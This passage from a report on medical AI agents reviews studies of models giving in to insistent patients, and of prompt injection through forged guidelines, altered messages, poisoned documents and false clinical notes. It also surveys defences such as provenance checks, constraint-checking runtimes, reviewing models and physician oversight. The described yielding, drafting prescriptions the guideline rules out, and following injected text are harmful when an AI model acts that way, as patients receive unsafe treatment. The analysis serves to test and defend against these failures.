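None of these studies measured what happens to patients when an agent escalates every case with a missing fact. In the Indian data, the models found insufficient information in 25.2% of romanised non-emergencies, compared with 12.8% of those in native script. If a clinic sent all these cases to a nurse, people with non-emergencies who type in Roman letters would wait for one about twice as often as those who use native script, and the longer queue could delay real emergencies. The agent should therefore ask a plain question first where it safely can, but escalate a possible emergency without waiting for the answer.

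## Users who press for something the guideline rules out

An agent can have every fact it needs, apply the rule correctly and then abandon the rule because the user keeps asking. The Leeds agent did this when it drafted a penicillin prescription for the girl with a FeverPAIN score of 1. Her mother had written about their old doctor and the Saturday flight but had given no new information about the illness.

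Researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to yield to what the user wants or believes, against the evidence. Users can trigger it by insisting, showing distress, claiming a qualification or confidently stating a wrong opinion. Training probably contributes, because developers tune models to give replies that people rate highly, which may reward agreeing with the user as well as being right.

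An agent isn't giving in to pressure when it changes its answer because the user has reported something that the rule depends on. If the mother writes that her daughter developed a fever overnight, the girl's score rises to 2 and NICE allows a back-up prescription. The agent should then change its answer, however rude the mother has been.

### Ten rounds with a persistent patient

*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in October 2025. Each played an emergency doctor, with the relevant guideline in its system prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash played a patient who wanted something the guideline advised against: opioids for a strained back, antibiotics for viral sinusitis, or a CT scan for a headache typical of migraine. The patient used one of five tactics: fear, stories about friends or other doctors, relentless demands, treating the request as already settled, or citing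 supposed studies. The patient kept pressing for ten exchanges, however often the doctor refused. Each model had 75 conversations, making 1,425 in all.

The share of conversations in which the doctor agreed to the request ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model.

| Model | Opioids | Antibiotics | CT scan | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 52% | 17.3% |
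| GPT-5 Mini | 56% | 32% | 52% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 60% | 68% | 46.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64% | 100% | 100% | 88.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Newer and larger models did not consistently resist pressure better, although the researchers didn't test this formally. GPT-5 Mini gave in far more often than the older GPT-4.1 Nano (9.3%), but less often than the still older GPT-3.5 Turbo (64.0%). The average rate of giving in varied little by tactic, from 35.1% to 39.3%, but the study was too small to detect differences between tactics of less than about 15 percentage points.

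Across all models, patients got the CT scan most often (44.0%) and the opioids least often (27.2%). Peng and colleagues suggest that models give more weight to vivid harms, such as addiction, than to diffuse ones, such as radiation exposure. If they are right, antibiotics for a sore throat are a difficult case, because much of the harm comes from resistance that builds up across a population.

Peng and colleagues conclude that a deployer can't rely on prompts alone. Their results support this only for the rather soft prompt they used, which told the doctor to "consider" guidelines and described patient satisfaction as important. McCauley and colleagues found that firmer wording helped weaker models a great deal, so some of these failure rates might fall with a stricter prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no failures in 75 conversations, but its true failure rate could still be almost 5%, and all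 75 were about the same three patients.

### Holding an answer after a challenge

A model that ignores a misleading first message may still give in when the user disputes its answer. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (Manczak, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls resistance to a misleading first message shallow robustness, and the ability to keep a correct answer through later challenges deep robustness. The paper's test, MedQA-Followup, uses 1,273 of the MedQA exam questions. The table shows the accuracy of five models from 2025, averaged over several versions of each kind of message.

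| Model | No interference | Wrong suggestion in first message | Wrong suggestion after answering | Misleading context after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2% | 89.3% | 48.6% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5% | 92.1% | 89.5% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.5% | 89.6% | 87.0% | 50.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 84.7% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 56.9% |
| MedGemma 4B | 64.2% | 53.1% | 54.2% | 40.0% |

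The wrong suggestions were a sentence or two long, such as a claim that a senior clinician believed the answer was C. The misleading context was a passage of background information, and it lowered accuracy more than the suggestions did in every model. In the worst version, the user claimed to have found the passage, and Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell to 13.5%.

This is partly because, for the two most damaging versions of the passages, GPT-4.1 wrote medically accurate text that gave plausible reasons for the second most likely answer without contradicting the correct one. A model can discount somebody's opinion, but here it had to weigh arguments whose statements could all be true. The mother in Leeds might similarly paste in a paragraph about how untreated strep can lead to rheumatic fever, which is correct but doesn't change her daughter's score.

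The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of giving reasons, because the short suggestions named a random wrong answer while these passages argued for the most tempting one. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, made a fairer comparison by proposing the same kind of plausible wrong diagnosis with and without supporting reasons. GPT-5, with no extended reasoning, abandoned a correct diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the clinician gave reasons and 16.5% when the clinician only asserted the alternative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned a correct diagnosis more often without reasons (73.9%) than with them (42.9%). A deployer therefore has to test both kinds of challenge.

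### How much pressure, and about what

How often models yield to users varies greatly between studies, partly because some simulated users push much harder than others. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials on five open-weight models. After a single challenge, the models reversed 7.0% of their correct answers. The rate was 9.0% when the user claimed to be a physician and 5.1% when the user was a layperson.

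*MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) tested 20 models in 600 scripted conversations, each with five messages from a user who held an unsafe belief. The models endorsed the belief in 5.9% of replies to the first message. The rate rose to 58.5% once the user cited personal experience, and to 75.7% by the fifth message, when the user demanded agreement. The judge counted a reply as unsafe if it supported the belief at all, even with warnings attached, so these figures include some hedged agreement. GPT-5.4-Mini did best, but it gave at least one unsafe reply in half of its conversations.

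Ping and colleagues found that yielding varied more between medical questions than between models, whereas in SycoEval-EM the choice of model mattered most. But SycoEval-EM had only three scenarios, which gave the subject of the request little chance to make a difference. The subject can matter a lot, since GPT-5 never gave in over antibiotics yet ordered more than half of the unnecessary scans. If the Leeds practice later lets its agent handle requests for sleeping tablets, it will need to test those separately.

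Newer models still change their answers under pressure, though not always to what the user wants. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (October 2026) tested nine models with a simulated patient who repeated a mistaken belief over three messages but never added a symptom. When the belief was close to the correct diagnosis, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. But they changed their leading diagnosis in 29.5% and 41.5% of conversations, often to something the patient hadn't suggested. Across the nine models, the leading diagnosis changed 65.0% of the time when the patient expressed doubt without naming an alternative.

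The researchers had turned off the models' reasoning modes, and the patients used more medical language than most people would. Even so, the result shows a gap in tests that only count how often users get their way. The Leeds agent could refuse to draft a penicillin prescription but, still trying to satisfy the mother, tell her that the girl needs a throat swab, which would also break the guideline.

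### Firm with everybody

An agent that never changes its answer would score perfectly on a test of resistance. Lopez and colleagues measured the downside of such firmness in a paper that first appeared in March 2026, using 61 published hospital cases and 21 configurations of eight models. A simulated clinician argued for the correct diagnosis when the model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong one when the model was right.

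| Model | Changed a wrong diagnosis to the right one | Changed a right diagnosis to the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3-80B Instruct | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, no extended reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% |
| Qwen3-80B Thinking | 11.9% | 6.6% |

GPT-4o agreed with almost anything. GPT-5 with reasoning was much harder to mislead, but it also rejected nearly three-quarters of the correct arguments. Doctors would learn little from whether either model agreed with them.

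A clinician's opinion can also influence a model before any argument starts. When Lopez and colleagues included an expert's list of possible diagnoses with the case, the models named the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often, partly because they could copy it from the list. A misleading list lowered the rate by an average of 5.4 points, and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o. A doctor who wants a model's independent opinion should therefore ask for it before giving her own.

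The Leeds practice needs an agent that keeps to the thresholds when a user presses it but takes new facts into account. The practice can test for both with pairs of conversations. In one, the mother demands penicillin four times. In the other, she makes the same demands but mentions in the third message that her daughter now has a fever. The agent passes only if it keeps its answer in the first and recalculates the score in the second.

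### A good refusal

After the mother's fourth message, the agent might reply:

> I can see you're worried about her and about Saturday. I can't prepare an antibiotic prescription, because her cough and runny nose suggest a virus, and antibiotics don't work on viruses. Pain relief and plenty to drink should make her more comfortable, and I can book a call with one of our doctors if you'd like to talk it through. Has anything changed since you first wrote? Please tell me if she gets a fever or you see pus on her tonsils, because that could change the advice. If she has difficulty breathing, call 999 straight away.

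This acknowledges her concern without treating it as a reason to prescribe. It keeps to the rule, explains it in terms of her daughter's illness instead of citing practice policy, and offers the help the rule allows. It includes the question because a parent who keeps insisting may have noticed something she hasn't yet described.

If the agent tells parents which signs would change the decision, honest parents will know when to get back in touch. A determined parent could use that information to invent a fever, but requiring an examination can guard against invented symptoms. The sinusitis patient in SycoEval-EM had been ill for eight days, and under the guideline, ten days of symptoms is a sign of bacterial infection. A doctor could refuse antibiotics and still tell that patient exactly when to return.

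A vague reply is also a failure, because a mother who gets one will probably ask again or look for antibiotics elsewhere. Automated grading can miss these replies. Two physicians reviewed 95 of the SycoEval-EM conversations and agreed closely with the panel of model judges about which doctors had given in. But one physician found that the doctor had dodged the request in 5.3% of the conversations and the other found 10.5%, while the panel found none.

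### What reduces yielding

Choosing a different model can make the biggest difference, judging by the spread between models in SycoEval-EM. Deployers can also change the prompt, but this helps less. An explicit instruction not to be sycophantic lowered the share of unsafe replies in MedPRESS from 58.0% to 43.9%. When Ping and colleagues put the verified answer in the system prompt, reversals after a challenge fell only from 7.8% to 6.3%. The same text worked better against a false claim in the user's first message, cutting errors from 3.7% to 1.3%. Supplying the right guideline therefore seems to help more at the start of a conversation than after an argument has begun.

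Extra training on medical material helped in one direct comparison. Gemma-3-27B changed its leading diagnosis in 79.2% of conversations where the patient's belief was close to the truth, while MedGemma-27B, its medical version, did so in 48.3%. More reasoning had mixed effects in Joy and Farhan's tests, delaying the first unsafe reply by an average of 1.8 messages in GPT-OSS-20B but bringing it forward by 0.4 in Phi-4-Mini.

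Lopez and colleagues added a statement to the clinician's input saying that the clinician was not confident in the reasoning. For GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, this recovered the correct diagnoses lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of good input. The Leeds practice could label a parent's opinions about treatment in the same way. It should not label her whole message as doubtful, because the agent may then discount a real fever.

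They also ran each case 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. Of the clinician's suggestions that could have killed a patient, the models repeated 32.1% at least once in 20 runs, but only 5.3% passed the filter. The improvement over a single answer would be smaller, because one answer would not contain every suggestion that appeared across the 20 runs. The filter also removed about a fifth of the helpful recommendations, and it can't help if a model repeats a harmful suggestion every time.

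A practice with a rule executor can also have its software rerun the executor after each message and reject a new draft prescription unless a recorded fact has changed. The mother's fourth request would then have no effect on the decision, but a new fever would. The doctor who signs the prescription would still have to check the recorded fever against the mother's messages.

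## Forged guidelines and instructions hidden in the input

Someone can also try to replace the agent's guideline with a forged one, rather than ask the agent to depart from it. Suppose a father pastes a page with NICE's name at the top into his message to the Leeds practice. According to the page, children with a FeverPAIN score of 1 now qualify for penicillin. If the agent accepts the page as genuine, it will draft the prescription and describe it as NICE's advice.

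The agent's tendency to follow the documents it is given lets a deployer adapt it, but also makes it vulnerable to forged ones. The models Bergamaschi and colleagues tested followed the wrong monograph as well as the right one, and a forger can exploit this.

Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input so that the model obeys someone who lacks the authority to instruct it. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* describes the injected text as input that the model interprets as instructions instead of data. In medicine, a false statement about what specialists recommend can also change a treatment, even if the text contains no instruction.

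### Three entry points

| Entry point | Who could put text there | Example at the Leeds practice |
|---|---|---|
| The user's message | The user, or software that alters the message on its way | A pasted page with a false threshold |
| A retrieved document | Anyone who can edit the collection, or whose web page a search returns | A stored guideline with a changed dose |
| A tool result or medical record | Anyone whose writing ends up in the record, or who controls a connected system | A false recommendation in an uploaded letter |

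The user may be the victim rather than the attacker. A parent, for example, wouldn't know that somebody had edited the practice's guideline collection, or that a malicious browser extension was adding text to her messages.

*Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a study of healthcare agents, points out that prompts mix data with instructions, so ordinary tampering with a database can turn into prompt injection. In a conventional system, a tampered field in a record shows the doctor one wrong fact, but in an agent's input it could contain a sentence that changes how the agent handles the whole case.

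### Altered messages in simulated consultations

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (JAMA Network Open, 2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues altered patients' messages before the models received them. They wrote 12 scenarios and ran each one six times on each of three small commercial models, three times with the alteration and three times without, for a total of 216 dialogues. In some alterations, they used the patient's own details to make a poor treatment sound reasonable. For the most dangerous drugs, they cited invented studies or guidelines.

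The models recommended the unsafe treatment in 102 of the 108 altered dialogues (94.4%) and in four of the 108 unaltered ones. The patient then asked about safety, and the last column shows how often the model still gave the unsafe advice in its next reply.

| Model | Unsafe recommendation | Unsafe advice after the safety question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
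| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |

One scenario at the highest harm level tested whether models would recommend thalidomide, which can cause severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea. Claude 3 Haiku refused in all three runs, while the other two models recommended it every time. The paper reports unsafe recommendations in 33 of 36 dialogues at this level, but it lists five scenarios, which would make 45 dialogues. The researchers probably swapped this figure with the 42 of 45 they report for the level below, though both rates are above 90%.

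The 108 altered dialogues come from only 12 scenarios, each run nine times. They show that these models failed easily on the chosen topics, but they are not enough to predict the failure rate on other topics.

In October 2025, the researchers tested three stronger models on the thalidomide scenario. Code simulating malicious browser software added hidden instructions to the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended thalidomide in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended it in four of five. None of the models recommended it in the 15 runs without the hidden instructions.

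Claude Sonnet 4.5 never gave in to the insistent patients in SycoEval-EM. The injection test covers only one scenario, but it suggests that a model that resists pressure from patients may still follow hidden instructions, so a deployer has to test for both.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, gave the attacker even more control by replacing the normal prompt with a malicious one. In tests on real patients' notes, GPT-4o's rate of recommending vaccination fell from 88.1% to 6.5%, and its rate of suggesting a dangerous drug combination rose from 1.0% to 61.2%. GPT-4o was no more resistant than the older GPT-4. These figures are more relevant to attacks by an outsider who can edit a deployer's system prompt than to a father pasting in a page.

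### Messages compared with documents

*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) compared malicious text in the user's message with malicious text in a retrieved document. It tested 13 open models, all older than the current generation, and a model judge rated the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. The table shows five of the models with no added defence. Severe harm means a rating of 3 or 4, and the last column counts answers rated 2 or higher.

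| Model | Severe harm, user's message | Severe harm, document | Moderate or severe harm, document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 68.7% | 1.6% | 59.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 65.7% | 7.8% | 53.1% |
| MedGemma-27B | 67.2% | 26.6% | 56.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.6% | 37.5% | 59.4% |
| MMed-Llama-3-8B | 94.0% | 64.1% | 92.2% |

Malicious documents led to less severe harm than malicious messages in every model tested, but still caused at least moderate harm more than half the time. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers built the message attacks from medical exam questions and the document attacks from questions about research papers. Each rate is also based on only about 65 cases.

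All the rates may be too high because the judge's output was unusable for 27.2% of the attacked answers, and the researchers counted those answers as unsafe. They argue that this is the cautious choice for a safety test, but it makes the percentages a poor estimate of how many patients would receive harmful advice. The researchers also always included the malicious document in the input, so the test doesn't measure how often a search would return it.

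The defences had uneven effects. One system prompt told the model to prioritise its instructions over retrieved text. This lowered severe harm from documents from 7.8% to 1.6% for Qwen-2.5-72B (from about five cases to one), but raised it from 64.1% to 71.9% for MMed-Llama-3-8B. Using a smaller model to remove instructions from documents raised it further, to 75.0%. Combining defences could also make a model less useful. Meditron-70B refused 16.0% of harmless questions without any defence and 33.6% with the combination.

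### A genuine excerpt beside an altered one

A forger can also change one detail in a real guideline. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 500 written hospital cases. For each case, the model received a genuine guideline excerpt and a copy with one change, in random order, and had to pick the more trustworthy one. Models picked the altered copy in 40.6% of 10,500 choices, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

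| Change to the excerpt | Altered excerpt chosen |
|---|---|
| Drug warning removed | 61.7% |
| Allergy information removed | 54.9% |
| Contraindication removed | 54.9% |
| Dose changed | 54.2% |
| Recommendation applied to the wrong patients | 49.9% |
| False endorsement added | 47.4% |
| Recommendation reversed | 44.2% |
| Order to prefer this version added | 43.8% |
| Invented citation added | 39.3% |
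| Version marked as archived | 11.9% |

The models did worst on the changes most likely to injure a patient. Even DeepSeek Reasoner, which was right 78.2% of the time overall, fell below 50% when a warning was missing or a dose was wrong. The rates for individual changes are less certain than the overall rate because their counts add up to 12,002 choices instead of 10,500.

Models picked the first excerpt 72.7% of the time. They chose correctly 82.3% of the time when the genuine excerpt came first, but only 36.7% of the time when the altered one did. In about two-thirds of the wrong choices, the model had described the excerpts as equivalent. Most failures therefore seem to happen because the model overlooks the change, not because it finds the altered text more convincing.

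This forced choice differs from real use in ways that could make the danger look larger or smaller. The models had to pick an excerpt, but a deployer could tell its agent to escalate whenever two versions disagree. Picking the altered excerpt also wouldn't always harm the patient. The cases listed allergies, so a model might have avoided the wrong drug even without the guideline's warning. The researchers didn't test this, because they didn't ask the models to treat anyone.

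However, the models in Omar and colleagues' study had the genuine text for comparison. If somebody replaces a guideline in a practice's collection, the agent may receive only the altered version, so the 40.6% figure does not measure how often a forged guideline would change a patient's treatment. The effect of order is more likely to carry over to deployed agents, because search software also returns documents in some order, and an agent may favour the top result for no medical reason.

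### False notes that read like clinical opinions

Injected text is especially hard to recognise in a medical record, because doctors routinely write opinions and recommendations there. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) took 591 exam cases and added a passage to each that promoted a wrong answer. They used eight kinds of passage, two written as orders to the model and six written to persuade it. They counted an attack as successful if the model changed a previously correct answer to the one the passage promoted.

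The researchers tested two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. They ran each model alone and in MDAgents, a system that can have several copies of the model discuss a case.

| Defence | Qwen alone | Qwen in MDAgents | Llama alone | Llama in MDAgents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 26.8% | 52.2% | 60.9% |
| Warning in the prompt | 20.1% | 18.7% | 51.0% | 61.1% |
| Markers around the record | 30.3% | 27.8% | 53.6% | 62.0% |
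| Finding and removing injected text | 14.3% | 15.0% | 17.7% | 23.9% |
| Checking opinions against findings | 4.1% | 3.7% | 5.6% | 7.4% |

Discussion among the copies didn't consistently help, because they had all read the same false passage. With Llama, most of a team agreed on a wrong answer in about one in five cases before the attack and in almost two-thirds after it.

Existing defences worked better against orders than against persuasion. A note citing a false consensus among specialists contains no instructions, so a filter that searches for instructions misses it. In MDAgents, such a note changed 31% of Qwen's correct answers and 44% of Llama's, even with the existing defence that worked best against it.

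When a system had followed the false passage, the researchers separately asked the same model whether the patient's findings supported the passage, and the model rejected it 84% to 89% of the time.

They based their own defence, the last row of the table, on this result. A small model first sorts the record's sentences into findings, such as symptoms and test results, and opinions, such as diagnoses and recommendations. Another model looks for any opinion that could have influenced the decision. If it finds one, it checks all the opinions against the findings and its own medical knowledge. The software then deletes any that fail, and the system decides again.

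This defence relies on the clinical findings being correct. If somebody changes a laboratory value or adds pus to the description of a boy's tonsils, the defence will test the opinions against a false fact. Sakib and colleagues say that such changes have to be checked at the source of the data.

A bigger problem for local guidelines is that the defence also deletes true statements the model can't confirm. On the hardest set of questions, MDAgents with Qwen was right 37% of the time. Adding a true note raised this to 83%, but the defence cut it to 52%. The model often can't confirm local rules, so in Leeds the checker might delete NICE's threshold. The researchers suggest giving the checker trusted clinical sources, but the deployer would then have to make sure nobody had altered them.

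### Attackers who learn from each reply

A defence that stops a fixed set of attacks may fail against someone who can revise the text after each reply. Pan and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive tests on the same exam questions. In one fixed test, they told every model that more than one option could be correct, and the median score fell from 86% to 80%. Their automated attacker, which adapts to each reply, overturned 69% of correct answers from o4-mini, the most resistant model.

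They ran a similar test on 192 open-ended health cases, in which the attacker tried to make a model break one specific requirement set by physicians, such as not prescribing antibiotics. The attacker succeeded in an average of 76% of attempts against the six strongest models. This test is closer to measuring guideline adherence than the exam test, but the attacker didn't use forged guidelines.

Sakib and colleagues' defence was also much weaker against an adaptive attacker. In 100 cases with Qwen, an attacker who could rewrite the text up to five times succeeded 27% to 35% of the time with the defence and 54% to 84% without it. A father who pastes a page into the conversation can see each reply and try again, but someone who edits a stored guideline usually can't see what the agent tells patients, so adaptive tests are most important for text in the user's message.

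*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026), a Nature paper about an agent called MIRA, reports that none of 880 injection attempts succeeded. The attempts targeted the simulated patient, to see whether it would reveal its diagnosis too early. The result makes MIRA's diagnostic scores more credible, because the agent was less likely to have obtained the answer from the patient, but it provides no evidence about whether a forged guideline would mislead MIRA.

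### Checking where a document came from

A reader may not be able to tell from the wording that a guideline is forged. For example, advice that English doctors consider antibiotics for a child with a score of 3 was correct in January 2023 but wrong by March. To decide whether to use a document, software needs its provenance, which is the record of who issued it, how it reached the collection and whether anybody has changed it.

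The Leeds practice can start by accepting guidelines only through its own approval process. The agent can then read and discuss the father's page but not treat it as a guideline, however official it looks. The same restriction should apply to letters in the medical record and pages from an open web search.

To detect later changes, the practice can keep a trusted copy of each approved document. Before using a document, software can compare it with the trusted copy or calculate its hash and compare that with a stored one. A hash is a short code calculated from the text that will almost certainly change if even one character does. Either check would catch the missing warnings that the models in Omar and colleagues' study overlooked, without any medical judgement. The practice has to store the trusted copy or hash where people who can edit the working collection can't change it.

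A digital signature also shows who approved a document. The issuer creates the signature with a secret key, and software uses a matching public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact text. If a health authority doesn't sign its guidelines, the practice can sign its own approved copies, including any excerpts. An old edition still has a valid signature, so the software also has to check the dates. A document signed with a stolen key will also pass the signature check.

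The model itself can also be altered. Yang, Jin and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-4o on examples that discouraged vaccination. It scored 78.9% on a medical exam, compared with 81.9% for a copy trained on clean examples. A practice that obtained the altered model would probably not detect the change from its exam score, so it should also check who supplied the model and whether anyone has modified it.

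Separating data from instructions within the model's input is harder. The markers that Sakib and colleagues put around the record did not reduce successful attacks in MDAgents or in either model alone. With a rule executor, the father's page can't change the threshold, but it might still make the model record a symptom that his daughter doesn't have.

A medical practice can reduce the risk from forged guidelines and hidden instructions by limiting how much free text reaches the model. Its software can read a date of birth or an allergy code directly from the record instead of passing on a whole letter. When the agent does need a letter, the software can attach the author's name and the date. A doctor who sees that a recommendation came from an uploaded file with no known author can check it before signing the prescription.

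## Limits enforced outside the language model

An external limit is a check or restriction outside the language model that the model's output cannot change. A father might use a forged page to persuade the Leeds agent that his daughter needs penicillin, but the agent still can't send a prescription if the practice never gave it a way to do so. Ordinary software can enforce an external limit, and so can a doctor who has to approve each prescription. Some developers also have a second language model check the first, but a user may be able to mislead both.

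### Limits in ordinary software

The simplest limit is a closed list of permitted actions. The software around the agent rejects any tool request that isn't on the list, whatever led the model to make it. At the Leeds practice, the list might consist of reading a child's record, booking a call and drafting a prescription for one of three antibiotics. But the list can't stop a permitted action at the wrong time, such as drafting penicillin for a girl who scores 1. It also gives little protection if one of the tools is too general, because an agent that can run its own code or open any web page may find another route to the prescribing system.

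Dose and interaction checks compare a draft prescription with the patient's age, weight, allergies and other medicines. They can catch a tenfold overdose regardless of the model's confidence. They will miss an unrecorded allergy or a medicine the family bought without a prescription. They also don't check whether the patient needs the drug, so a correct dose of unnecessary penicillin will pass.

A constraint-checking runtime is software that tests every action, with its details and the history of the conversation, before carrying it out. The practice could allow an antibiotic draft only if three conditions hold:

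- The rule executor has permitted an antibiotic on the facts now recorded.
- The parent has answered the question about allergies.
- The child has no other antibiotic draft from the past week.

The runtime ignores the model's justification for the draft. It should refuse the action if a check crashes or the record system is unavailable. Like the rule executor, the runtime can't detect a false symptom in the record, and an agent might add one after a refusal. The runtime should therefore send the case to a doctor when a recorded fact changes just after a refusal.

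These limits control what the agent does, but not what it tells people. An agent without a prescribing tool could still advise a mother to give her daughter leftover penicillin. Software can block particular words, but no list can cover every way to phrase that advice.

### A second model that checks each reply

A reviewing model can recognise advice in wording that nobody anticipated. Google's researchers used one in guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), a version of their medical agent AMIE described in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). g-AMIE gathers the patient's history but must leave individual medical advice to a physician. The researchers defined such advice as a diagnosis for that patient or a recommendation about treatment, tests, referral or lifestyle.

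One model interviews the patient, forms a list of possible diagnoses that the patient doesn't see, and asks questions to narrow it. Before each reply is sent, a second model checks it for individual advice and rewrites it if necessary, up to three times. The researchers added this check because a worried patient may ask for a diagnosis, and a model trained to be helpful may give one despite its instructions. They gave the second model a detailed definition of advice and many examples.

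After the interview, the system writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reads both alongside the full transcript, edits them, then approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The researchers tested g-AMIE on 60 scenarios with actors playing the patients. Two groups of clinicians conducted the same interviews under the same ban on giving advice. One group had 20 primary care physicians with about five years' experience or less, and the other had ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants. More experienced physicians reviewed all the cases without knowing who had conducted each interview.

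| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

The first row means that g-AMIE gave advice in six of the 60 consultations, even though a second model checked every reply. With so few scenarios, the true rate could be from about 4% to 20%. The actors had instructions to ask about their diagnosis, but the study did not test insistent or deceptive patients.

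The comparison with physicians is a poor guide to how physicians usually perform, because they normally give advice and had to suppress that habit for the study. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates clinicians. The comparison also doesn't show how much the second model contributed, because the clinicians had no equivalent reviewer.

The ban on advice did not ensure a complete interview. g-AMIE covered 64.2% of the ten warning signs that the scenarios listed for the interviewer to cover, and the two groups of clinicians covered 40.0% and 51.7%.

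A reviewing model is less dependable than a runtime because it must interpret text. If it reads the patient's messages, instructions hidden in them can reach it too. A deployer can reduce this risk by showing it only the draft reply and the rule. That would usually be enough to enforce a ban on all advice, but a reviewer checking NICE's antibiotic thresholds also needs the child's symptoms. Using a model from another developer may help, although the same false statement could still mislead both. If the reviewer rejects every rewrite, ordinary software can send a fixed message saying that a doctor will be in touch.

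### A clinic study with a doctor watching

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested another version of AMIE with real patients at a primary care practice in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults completed a text conversation with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and 98 of them attended the appointment. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses, as suggestions to discuss with their clinician.

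A physician watched each conversation live over a shared screen. The physician had to stop the conversation if the patient seemed at risk of harming themselves or others, became very distressed by the AI, or asked to end it, or if the conversation might cause clinical harm. None had to be stopped.

Zero stops among 98 patients puts the 95% upper bound on the stop rate at about 3%, by the same calculation used earlier for 300 clean tests. The researchers changed the underlying model from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash halfway through, so each model handled only about 50 conversations, and the bound for each is nearly 6%.

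The patients were also a low-risk group. Clinic staff had already decided that these patients did not need emergency care, and the researchers excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. Two patients had to leave the study when one of those subjects came up in the chat, because their records gave a different reason for the visit from the one they wanted to discuss. Software that excludes patients based on their records would have made the same mistake.

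The supervising physicians made no stops, but they did step in with remarks three times. Once, they asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Another time, they clarified when a patient should seek emergency care. The third time, they corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

The patient's own clinician received the transcript and a summary before the appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys clinicians returned, they reported that they had not had a chance to read either. A clinic that relied on clinicians to catch the agent's mistakes would have had no check at those visits.

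### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing an agent that could eventually act without a doctor's prior approval. In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce announced in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* that the health technology company Doctronic would use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. Patients prove their identity and answer questions about their health, and the agent checks their prescription history. It then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician.

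Utah allowed Doctronic's AI-driven prescription renewals through regulatory mitigation, which means relaxing or setting aside a rule for one company for a limited time. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company followed the contract.

The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The agreement lasts 12 months, and either party can end it at any time for any reason. Doctronic must send the office a monthly report with the number of renewals its agent accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, and excerpts from a random sample of cases. Patients keep their right to sue if the agent harms them.

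The agent works from a closed list of about 190 drugs. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes them as common maintenance medicines and excludes controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The agent may only renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, and may not start a drug or change a dose. If software enforces these limits, a deceptive patient can obtain at most another supply of a listed drug that a clinician has already prescribed. The limits don't prevent the agent from renewing a listed drug that the patient should stop taking.

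The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases of decreasing physician review.

| Phase | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reviews and approves every renewal before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Reviews renewals soon after the agent issues them |
| 3 | Reviews a random sample |

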